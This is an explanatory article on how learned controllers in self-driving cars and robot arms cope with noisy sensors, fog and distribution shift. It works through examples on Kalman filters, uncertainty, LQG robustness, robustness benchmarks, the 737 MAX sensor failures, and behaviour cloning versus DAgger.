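# Learned controllers, imprecise sensors and uncertain operating conditions

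## What must a controller know before it acts?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions. Examples range from the very simple controller in a thermostat to an airliner's autopilot and the software of a self-driving car. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote controllers by hand, from equations describing the machine and its sensors. In a learned controller, at least one part that affects the action is a neural network trained on data. An optimisation program adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The learned part may be the perception of the surroundings, the prediction of what will happen next, or the policy that picks the action.

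A learned controller's training examples come from particular sensors in particular conditions. The machine may later run with a dirty lens or in weather missing from those examples, and the controller's fitted weights will not necessarily change in response. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift.

In a hypothetical example, a car has one forward camera and no radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and its network learned from clear-weather footage. The car drives into a fog bank at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour). Its camera system can pick out a stationary vehicle at 150 metres in clear air but only at 50 metres in this fog. The car starts braking half a second after the camera captures an image, and the brakes then reduce its speed by 6 metres per second every second. These numbers, and all those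 given for this car below, are invented. The car covers 12.5 metres before it brakes and another 52 while braking, so it needs about 65 metres to stop. In clear air it would have 85 metres to spare, but in the fog it hits the stationary vehicle at about 13 metres per second.

### Once round the loop

The state is the set of facts about the car and its surroundings that determine what happens next, given the action. Here it includes the car's speed, its position in the lane, and the gap to whatever is ahead. The software has no direct access to any of this. It has observations, which engineers commonly write as

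y = h(x) + v

where x is the state, h(x) is what an ideal sensor of this type would report in that state, v is the error, and y is the reading that arrives. If the true gap is 80 metres and the camera system reports 83, then h(x) is 80 and v is 3.

From the readings so far the controller computes an estimate of the state. This may be a single best guess, or a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states given all the observations. The estimate leads to an action u, such as a certain pressure on the brakes, and the action leads to a new state:

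next x = f(x, u) + w

Here f describes how the car responds, and w represents disturbances such as a gust of wind. The sensor then reads the new state, and the loop repeats.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls this the see-think-act cycle and stresses that a robot's actions shape what it observes next. If the estimated gap is wrong, the car brakes by the wrong amount and ends up in a different place, where the camera takes a different picture. This feedback often corrects the mistake, but it can also carry the car into situations that are rare in the training data.

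The circle is also a simplification, because its parts run at different rates. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the three-dimensional map updates twice a second, the planner runs 10 times a second and the flight controller 200 times. The planner therefore always works from information of different ages. If the car above used a map that was half a second old, it would have travelled 12.5 metres since the map was updated.

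### Noise, bias, dropout and delay

The letter v covers errors that behave very differently. Random noise scatters readings around the true value, and averaging reduces it. If single readings of the gap scatter by 2 metres, the mean of 25 independent readings scatters by only 0.4 metres. Bias shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If haze makes the camera system overestimate each gap by 10 metres, the average of a thousand frames is still 10 metres too high, though it appears more precise. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled physical systems, describes drift as bias that builds up slowly and may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate.

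Dropout means that no usable reading arrives. The sensor may go silent, or it may stick and repeat an old value, which is worse because a stuck value looks like a normal one. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on the wheel-speed sensors of heavy mobile robots, treats both faults the same way. The machine may keep running through a brief fault but has to stop if the fault persists. Delay gives a correct reading of a past state. At 25 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds corresponds to 5 metres of travel. Strictly, neither dropout nor delay fits the equation as it stands, since dropout gives no fresh y and delay gives a y that belongs to an earlier x.

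Fog can cause several of these errors at once without breaking the camera, so a self-test of the camera's electronics could still pass. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems with cameras, lidars and radars by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. A damaged lens or a misaligned camera is a fault in the strict sense of ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics. Fog falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but still perform inadequately.

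### Where the learning sits

Learning can enter the loop in three main places, and the place decides what an engineer can inspect afterwards.

The most conservative design puts learned perception in front of a conventional controller. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) uses a dashboard camera as its example. A learned map turns each image into a few numbers, such as the car's position, and a hand-designed controller acts on them. The paper treats the camera and map together as a "virtual sensor" with a bound on its error. In the notation above, y is the network's output, and v includes the network's errors as well as the camera's. The simplest version, the certainty-equivalent controller, treats the learned map as if it were true (*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, 2020). Most larger driving systems of this family are pipelines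 with separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says this arrangement makes debugging easier and lets engineers replace parts one at a time.

In another design, the network learns f, a model of what happens next, instead of h, and a planner uses that model to compare possible actions. Gammelli and colleagues describe the current form, the world model, which learns from images and video to predict how the surroundings will develop. The characteristic mistake in this design is a wrong prediction. For example, a model fitted on dry roads may predict too short a stopping distance on a wet road, even if it locates the stationary vehicle perfectly.

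A direct policy maps observations straight to actions. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a system that takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and returns a driving action. Such a system need not contain an explicit number for the gap ahead of the car. If the car fails to brake, an engineer cannot simply look up whether the system got the distance wrong or selected the wrong action despite a correct estimate.

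*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places three well-known driving systems, TransFuser, UniAD and LAV, close to a hybrid category because their training also includes intermediate perception tasks, although the literature usually labels them end-to-end. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded for much the same reason. The label is less useful than knowing whether a system produces some intermediate quantity that a person or another program can check.

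### Two questions for one camera

All three designs address the question "what is the state?", even if a direct policy does so only implicitly. There is a separate question: "am I in conditions where my answer can be trusted?" The difference shows up in the equations. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) lets the sensor output depend on the state and also on unmeasured features of the environment, such as lighting and weather. With c for these operating conditions, the observation becomes

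y = h(x, c) + v

Operating conditions change slowly, but they determine whether the controller works at all. The stated set of conditions for which a manufacturer designs an automated system is its operational design domain (ODD). A controller that estimates the state x but treats the conditions c as fixed at clear weather will keep using the clear-weather sensor model h in fog, even though fog changes h.

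In the fog, the car's image is grey beyond 50 metres, and the network reports no vehicle. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a stationary vehicle is between 50 and 150 metres ahead. In clear air, where the system detects 99 of 100 such vehicles and gives no false alarms, a report of "nothing detected" cuts that chance to about 1 in 10,000. In the fog, the system detects none of them at that range, so the same report leaves the chance at 1 in 100. The chance of a vehicle is therefore about a hundred times higher in the fog, but the controller can tell the two cases apart only if it knows c.

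A radar would help, since *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* lists good performance in various weather among radar's advantages. Without one, the controller has to detect fog from camera images that the fog has degraded.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a real case of this problem since October 2024 in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla had added a "degradation detection" system, which is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a condition or assumption still holds. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.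 Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, in each of which the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. One would fear such joint failures when a single type of sensor must both detect vehicles and show whether visibility is adequate. The agency has not found a defect, however, and the investigation continues.

An answer to the question about conditions is useful only if it can lead to action. One possible action is a handover, in which control passes from the learned controller to a person or to a simpler automatic backup controller. In the fog, the car might alert the driver, who takes the wheel, or a plain braking routine might take over. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks which reduced-visibility conditions lead the system to hand control to the driver and which it cannot recognise. NHTSA also asks for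 the time between an obscurity coming into view, its recognition, the alert and the disengagement. These delays matter because a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres each second.

### What kind of doubt?

If fog is so thick that a vehicle at 60 metres and a vehicle at 80 metres produce the same grey image, a controller cannot tell them apart from the image. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the observations or outcomes. More training data does not remove it, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce it. Adding a radar would do that here.

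Now suppose that a lorry 40 metres away is faint but visible to any human driver, and the network misses it because its training footage contained no fog. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge that suitable data could supply.

The data must be suitable because more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbook definitions often say it does. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a construction in which all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden bit. In a second region, the label equals the hidden bit. A model's prediction in the second region therefore has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the standard measure. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce that uncertainty, but one example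 from the second would remove it.

The result applies to the car if the two regions are sunshine and fog, although the construction is an extreme case, since real clear-weather footage does teach a network something about lorries in fog. Young also treats the intermediate case, in which a small share of the data comes from the second region, and shows that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If a fleet records fog in one frame out of 10,000, its network will learn about fog very slowly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for dropping the two terms because they cause confusion. They are still useful here because they distinguish uncertainty that another sensor could reduce from uncertainty that other data could reduce.

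A controller may attach a probability to its answer, and it is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies. If a car's software reports that it is "90 per cent sure the road is clear" on 1,000 occasions, the road should be clear on about 900 of them. But a controller that is calibrated over a mixture of conditions may be poorly calibrated in any one of them. Suppose 980 of those occasions were in clear weather, where the software was right 900 times, and 20 were in fog, where it was wrong every time. It would still be right on 900 of the 1,000 occasions, and so calibrated overall.

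### Assumptions on paper and assumptions in the weights

Conventional controllers still depend on assumptions. Among the standard methods that Dean and colleagues review, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control is optimal if the noise is normally distributed, while others assume only a limit on the noise's total energy or on its size at each instant. Because each design starts from an explicit noise model, Dean and colleagues can see immediately that linear-quadratic-Gaussian control is no longer guaranteed to be optimal with a camera, since the errors of learned perception will not be normally distributed.

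A written list can still be wrong or too short. Engineers add margins for gusts, wear and vibration, but *Systemization of Knowledge* notes that they can rarely anticipate everything a system will meet in its lifetime. Still, a person can dispute a written list and a program can check it. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks are possible even when the controller is a neural network. Its safety proof holds for a stated set of starting states, motion models and measurement models, and monitors estimate the probability that the real system is still inside that set.

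Training does not produce a list of the conditions a controller assumes. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) considers a vehicle that determines its position from camera images, and observes that the statistics of the measurement noise depend on how the perception map was trained and on which samples. An estimator tuned to those statistics does better than a more cautious one while conditions stay close to nominal, but its performance drops sharply when the real noise differs. The choice of training images therefore builds an assumed noise level into the system, even if nobody states it.

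Engineers can recover some of these assumptions by measurement. Dean and colleagues prove that, within a certain radius of a training example, the perception error is at most the error at that example plus a slope times the distance from it. If the network is off by 1 metre at a training image with a gap of 80 metres, and the slope is 0.1, the error at a gap of 90 metres is at most 2 metres. But the formula measures distance between states, and the basic proof assumes that the same state always produces the same image. The distance between a gap of 80 metres in fog and a gap of 80 metres in sunshine is therefore zero, and the formula still gives a bound of 1 metre. Dean and colleagues remark that many of their results extend to images that vary at random, provided the network's response to the variation is bounded. Engineers cannot tell from weights trained on clear-weather footage whether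 the response to fog is bounded, or how tightly.

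## How do imprecise sensors upset a learned controller?

Training settles how strongly a controller reacts to its sensor readings, and the best strength depends on how noisy the readings are. A system with a single number is enough to show this. Let x be the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, which varies around zero with a variance of 1. The sensor reports y = x + v, where the noise v averages zero, is independent of x and has a variance of 0.25. The controller estimates x by multiplying the reading by a fixed factor k. Its mean squared error is then

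(1 − k)² + k² × (noise variance)

The first term is the error from discarding part of the true signal, and the second is the error from letting noise through. Their sum is smallest when k = 1 / (1 + noise variance), which here gives k = 0.8 and a total error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

Given enough pairs of x and y, a training program will arrive at a factor of about 0.8 without the formula, by minimising the squared error. The finished system then contains the factor but no record of the noise variance it depends on. If the sensor ages and the noise variance rises to 1, the best factor falls to 0.5, but the system keeps using 0.8.

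| Factor | Error at noise variance 0.25 | Error at noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The system's error rises by 0.48, from 0.20 to 0.68. The worse sensor would add 0.30 even with the best factor, and the outdated factor adds the other 0.18. The outdated factor adds little error when the noise changes only slightly. If the noise variance rises only to 0.3, the error exceeds the best possible by about 0.001.

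Experiments with robots show both kinds of loss. In *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026), a simulated arm learned to fit cylindrical parts together while random noise disturbed its readings. In the last 400 of 2,000 episodes, it succeeded in 98.7 per cent of attempts without noise, 86.7 per cent at a noise level of 0.05 and 32.8 per cent at 0.2. The arm could adjust to the noise as it learned, so most of this loss probably comes from missing information, though 2,000 episodes may have been too few for it to adjust fully. The paper calls the last figure reasonable, but that seems too favourable because about two in three attempts failed.

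An outdated setting is the more likely cause of the trouble in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), where robots learn to catch balls. Under noisy observations, conventionally trained policies got worse as training continued, which the paper attributes to overfitting to perfect observations. Training with more noise, the obvious remedy, has a drawback, as the 0.31 in the table shows. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) trained robots to insert a peg into a hole whose reported position was off by about 1 millimetre. When the researchers raised the error to 2.5 millimetres for one type of policy, some training runs produced overly conservative policies that performed poorly.

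### Combining readings over time

A controller can reduce noise by using more than one reading. It often needs several anyway, because it cannot determine speed from a single position. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction.

Suppose the car is catching up with a lorry at 2.5 metres per second and measures the gap once a second. A second ago, the filter estimated the gap at 42.5 metres, with an error variance of 3, so it now predicts 40 metres. Because the lorry's speed varies a little, the error variance of the prediction grows by 1, to 4. Then a sensor with a noise variance of 12 reads 43 metres.

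gain = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

new estimate = 40 + 0.25 × (43 − 40) = 40.75 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3

The gain corresponds to the factor 0.8 above, which was 1 / (1 + 0.25). The variance is back at 3, so the next second starts from the same variance. A single reading has a typical error of 3.5 metres (the square root of 12), and the filter halves that to 1.7 metres.

If fog doubles the size of the camera's errors, the noise variance rises to 48, but the filter still assumes 12. Its true error variance settles at about 8.1, modestly worse than the 6.4 of a filter with the correct setting. The greater danger is that the filter still reports a variance of 3, because the formula for the variance uses the assumed noise, not the readings. A planner that relies on this figure will allow for errors of about 1.7 metres when they are about 2.8.

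### Acting on a belief

A Kalman filter's belief is a bell curve, which suits a gap of roughly 40 metres. It does not suit a road that is either clear or blocked, since the average of those two possibilities describes neither. The more general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It specifies how likely each new state is after each action, how likely each observation is in each state, and what each outcome costs. After taking action u and receiving reading y, the controller updates its belief b by the rule

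new b(x′) ∝ P(y | x′) × Σ P(x′ | x, u) b(x)

The sum over all the old states x gives a prediction of where the system might be now. Multiplying by the first factor then gives more weight to the states x′ that fit the reading well.

The best action may differ from the one that suits the most probable state. Suppose that slowing down carries a penalty of 5 units and always prevents a collision, while driving into a stationary vehicle carries a penalty of 1,000. In the earlier fog example, the chance of an unseen vehicle was 1 in 100, so driving on has an average penalty of 10 units and the car should slow down, even though the road is almost certainly clear. In clear air the chance was 1 in 10,000, so the average penalty is only 0.1 units and the car should keep its speed. Slowing down also gives the camera more time to detect a vehicle, and a controller that plans over beliefs can account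 for this.

Only small POMDPs can be solved exactly, so learned controllers usually rely on some form of memory instead. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to cap a bottle, assemble a syringe and close a marker pen while its fingers partly hid the objects from the camera. They used a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from one step to the next. With the same amount of training, it did better than a network that received the last eight frames. The summary serves as a belief, but an engineer cannot read a probability from it.

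### When estimation and control can be separate

Planning over beliefs is unnecessary in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, where the machine's behaviour is linear, the disturbances and sensor noise follow bell curves, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. The best controller consists of a Kalman filter and a feedback rule that treats the filter's estimate as the true state. Bernhardsson and Åström call this the certainty equivalence principle in *Control System Design*.

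A one-step example shows why it works. Suppose that the next state is x + u and the cost is its square. If the estimate is m and its error variance is P, the expected cost is

(m + u)² + P

The best action is u = −m, whatever the value of P. An engineer can therefore design the filter without knowing the costs, and the feedback rule without knowing the noise. This separation fails in the fog example, both because the cost of a collision isn't quadratic and because the car's speed affects how much information its camera provides.

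Even where the separation holds, the resulting controller is optimal only for the model the engineers wrote down. A feedback rule with access to the full state has a wide margin for error. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture, it stays stable if the actuators have at least half their expected effect, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

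Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. The actuator's true effect is m times what the filter assumes (m is now a multiplier, not an estimate). The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer gives to errors in the state, and σ is the strength of the disturbances the filter is designed to handle. If both equal 1, the limit is about 1.06, so an actuator 6 per cent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. When σ is a trillion, the limit is 1.0000002, according to calculations in a note titled *doyle counterexample*. The filter predicts the effect of every command, so its estimate is wrong if a command has a different effect.

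Many LQG controllers are robust, but Doyle proved that optimality does not guarantee robustness, so engineers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which makes it somewhat less accurate. In the note's calculations, one such choice restores nearly all of the lost margin. Low error on test data does not guarantee that a learned controller is robust either, because the test data also come from a model of the world.

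### Errors that do not average out

The errors of learned perception often depend on the state and are correlated from one reading to the next, unlike textbook noise, which is independent of both the state and earlier readings. Researchers on self-driving cars describe these errors with perception error models, which represent how a network's output differs from the truth without modeling how the network works. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lets the error depend on time, on the zone around the car and on conditions such as fog density. *PEM* (2023) adds the properties of the object, since a perception system detects large objects more easily and lidar works poorly on dark surfaces.

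Because the error depends on the state, a car's position estimate may get worse as the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, where accuracy matters more.

The errors also persist from frame to frame. Suppose a network misses lorries in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But if the network misses one lorry in ten in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual colour, the chance is 1 in 10. Both cases have the same average miss rate, so a test that reports only this average cannot distinguish them.

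Finally, the errors can be very large. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists random jumps separately from measurement noise and bounded bias, and *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) studies missed detections. If the network in the Kalman example briefly mistakes a bridge 140 metres away for the lorry, the filter moves its estimate from 40 metres to 65. Pei and colleagues had a similar problem with their robot hand. When its fingers covered an object, the tracker could lock onto the fingers instead, so they added a check that rejects an estimate if it disagrees with the measured depth.

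Constant offsets did more harm than random noise in tests by Pei and colleagues. They trained the hand with random position errors of 1 centimetre, and its score in simulation stayed above 60 per cent when these errors grew to 3 centimetres. With a large constant offset, however, the hand did worse at the syringe task than a version with no vision. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case, in which a constant shift of 0.1 in the reading of one leg angle left a simulated four-legged walker unable to walk.

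### A guarantee near the training data

eeNews Europe's *Transforming uncertain control systems* points out that if a sensor can misplace other cars by up to 1 metre, a safety margin of at least 1 metre covers the error. A neural network comes with no such limit on its error. Dean and colleagues derive one for states close to the training examples, using the slope bound described in the previous section. Their argument could be circular, because the perception error stays small if the car stays near the training examples, but the car stays near them only if the perception error is small.

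Some invented numbers show how they escape. Suppose that the planned route passes within 5 metres of the training examples. As in the earlier example, the network's error at those examples is at most 1 metre and the slope is 0.1. Suppose also that each metre of perception error pushes the car at most 2 metres further away. If e is the largest perception error, then

e ≤ 1 + 0.1 × (5 + 2e)

and so e is at most 1.9 metres, and the car stays within 8.8 metres of the examples. This works because the slope (0.1) times the controller's sensitivity (2) is less than 1. With a sensitivity of 10 the product would be 1, and the inequality would no longer limit the error. Dean and colleagues therefore design the controller to keep its sensitivity to perception errors low, at the cost of following the route less closely. For one class of systems, they prove that this caution is necessary: if the controller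 is too sensitive, some perception error within the slope bound makes it unstable.

The assumptions are strict. The engineers must know the machine's dynamics, the dynamics must be linear, and the slope bound must hold over the whole distance the car might stray. Estimating the slope takes extra samples around every training example, and the number of samples needed to cover that space with a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

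Dean and colleagues tested the method on images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated vehicle had idealised dynamics and followed a single reference path, yet the neural network needed about 30,000 training points. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, including LQG, treated the network's output as an ordinary signal and steered away from the data until perception failed. This is good evidence that a controller's own actions can make its perception fail, though the task was much simpler than driving in traffic.

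### Tests on robot arms

Most recent tests of whole policies use robot arms, and many involve vision-language-action models, which are direct policies that take camera images and a written instruction and return arm movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, with 22 kinds of disturbance applied one at a time. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of attempts without disturbances and 40 to 63 per cent with them. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, to a third of the normal rate on average. At the strengths tested, delayed commands reduced every model's success more than missing commands did.

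The type of noise matters as much as the amount. The model UniVLA kept about 60 per cent of its normal success rate under random pixel noise but only 2 per cent under motion blur. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) suggests a reason, as its own model coped with image corruption as long as the shapes and positions of objects remained recoverable. But models differ in which types of noise they tolerate. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026), SmolVLA succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with motion blur on its main camera, 52.5 per cent with simulated fog and 43 per cent with Gaussian blur.

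Some policies cope well with sensor noise. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model on the disturbances from an earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), without training it further. The paper reports 90 per cent success under sensor noise, compared with 97 per cent on the standard tasks. Success fell to 66 per cent when the camera's viewpoint changed, so sensor noise is not always the main problem.

Two benchmarks give different results for errors in the arm's readings of its own position. Chen and colleagues added noise of 1 to 5 centimetres and 5 to 15 degrees to the reported position of the gripper, and no model kept more than 51 per cent of its normal success rate. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, added up to 5 centimetres and 8 degrees, and most models lost less than 5 percentage points. Cui and colleagues suggest the models locate the arm from the camera images. They also added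 noise only to the readings sent to the learned policy, while the low-level controller that moves the joints kept its true readings. When they added 2 centimetres of noise to the low-level controller's estimate instead, one model's success rate fell from 96 to 47 per cent.

The larger angles in Chen and colleagues' test may explain part of the disagreement, but they can hardly explain all of it, because the model OpenVLA-OFT was tested in both studies and lost only 2 points at Cui and colleagues' highest setting. A claim that a policy tolerates position noise therefore means little without details of where the noise entered.

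Nearly all of these results come from simulation, where researchers know the true state. On real robots, the cause of a failure is harder to identify. *Play2Perfect* (2026) reports 18 failures in 60 real assembly trials. Its researchers could easily tell when the tracker had lost an object completely, but not whether smaller tracking errors had contributed to the other failures.

### The same failure without learning

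A bad sensor can also make a conventionally programmed controller act wrongly. The Boeing 737 MAX had such a controller, a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the left sensor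 read 74.5 degrees when the right one read 15.3.

In the notation used here, the Lion Air sensor's reading was y = x + 21. This bias persisted, so MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a fault, but not which sensor was wrong. In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered new software that compares the sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ too much.

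The assumption was at least visible in the design. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS dangerous, according to the 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

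## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

Distribution shift can affect several parts of the control loop, and a remedy for one kind of shift may do nothing for another. In the notation used so far, the sensor reading is y = h(x, c) + v and the next state is f(x, u) + w. A shift can therefore change which states x occur, how the sensors respond to them (h), or how the machine responds to the controller's actions (f).

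If the car with the forward camera learned on motorways and then drives through a village, only the states change. Its camera and brakes work as before, but it meets children on bicycles, who were rare in its footage. Fog changes h, because the same gap produces a different image. A wet road changes f. Suppose the car has learned to react when a stationary vehicle is 70 metres ahead, which leaves about 5 metres to spare on a dry road. If water halves its braking to 3 metres per second every second, it hits the vehicle at about 17 metres per second, and a more accurate camera would not have helped because the car had already measured the gap correctly.

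The controller can also cause a shift through the feedback described earlier. When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, its camera films the road from an angle that is rare in footage from careful drivers. This can happen on the same road, in the same weather and with the same sensors as in training. This kind of shift can also make the others worse. A car that brakes late in fog ends up close behind a lorry at high speed, a state that may be missing from its clear-weather training footage.

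### How small mistakes add up

The simplest way to train a policy from examples is behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, and fit a network to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such a policy's errors can compound, so that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

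Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Over the whole task, the chance that the policy leaves the expert's path is at most Tε. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and leaving the path costs up to T. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

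T × Tε = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 100 lost steps, the maximum possible. A policy could reach it by always making its one mistake at the first step and never recovering. If the chance of a mistake is instead 1 in 100 at every step, the policy leaves the path in 63 per cent of attempts and loses 37 steps on average. Either policy would score 99 per cent on a test using recorded driving. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself.

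The loss is much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, imagine that the learned policy controls the first part of the task and the expert takes over for the rest. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Moving the takeover one step later adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most

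uTε

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 1. If the expert needs five steps to bring the car back to the centre of the lane, u may be 5, which makes the bound 5. If a mistake puts the car in a ditch, u can be 100, and the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

The comparison of 100 with 1 also hides a change in the meaning of ε. In the linear bound, ε is the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself reaches. Behaviour cloning does not guarantee that this rate is as low as 0.01, because the training data may contain few such states.

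### Collecting corrections

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is Ross and colleagues' method for reducing a policy's error rate on the states it reaches when it acts. An expert first performs the task, and the engineers train a policy on the recordings. They then let the policy act while the expert supplies the right action for every state the policy visits. The engineers add these states and actions to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

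Ross and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. The policy set the steering five times a second from a small image of the game, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings contained no example of standing right next to one.

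Sixteen years later, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. DAgger requires a half-trained policy to act and an expert to label what it does, which is harder on a machine than in a game, where the kart returns to the track after a fall. Lemmel and colleagues point out that people are poor at specifying a full set of joint commands for a robot, and cannot do so at the speed of a control loop. Safer variants restrict when the policy may act. SafeDAgger, for example, trains a second model to predict whether the policy's action will be close to the expert's, and withholds control from the policy if not.

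DAgger corrects the shift that the policy's own actions cause. If every round takes place in sunshine, the policy will learn to recover from the edge of the lane in sunshine but may still fail in fog.

### When the action is a number

The error rate above counts mistakes, which suits a choice between a few buttons. For such choices, recent theory is more favourable to behaviour cloning than the quadratic bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to the expert's action. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the network's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in a given state and a single network that can represent the expert chooses the action at every step. Under these conditions, querying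 the expert, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement.

This result does not carry over to an expert who sets a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. A policy that steers by 2.01 degrees instead of 2.00 has made a mistake under the definition above, and it will make one at nearly every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a policy in this setting cannot match the expert as closely as the earlier theory requires. Its success depends instead on whether small errors grow or shrink.

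Suppose the car picks up 1 centimetre of new sideways error at each step. If the car and its policy together reduce any existing error by 10 per cent per step, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. If they increase the existing error by 10 per cent per step, the car is 11.6 metres off course after 50 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues study stable systems, in which disturbances die away both with the expert in control and with no control at all. They prove that for some tasks in these systems, every learned policy of a simple type (smooth and deterministic) has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, and the recordings are insufficient to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a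 poor imitation of either expert. In a simulation of such a system, random commands and no commands at all both left the system closer to the right path than the learned policies did.

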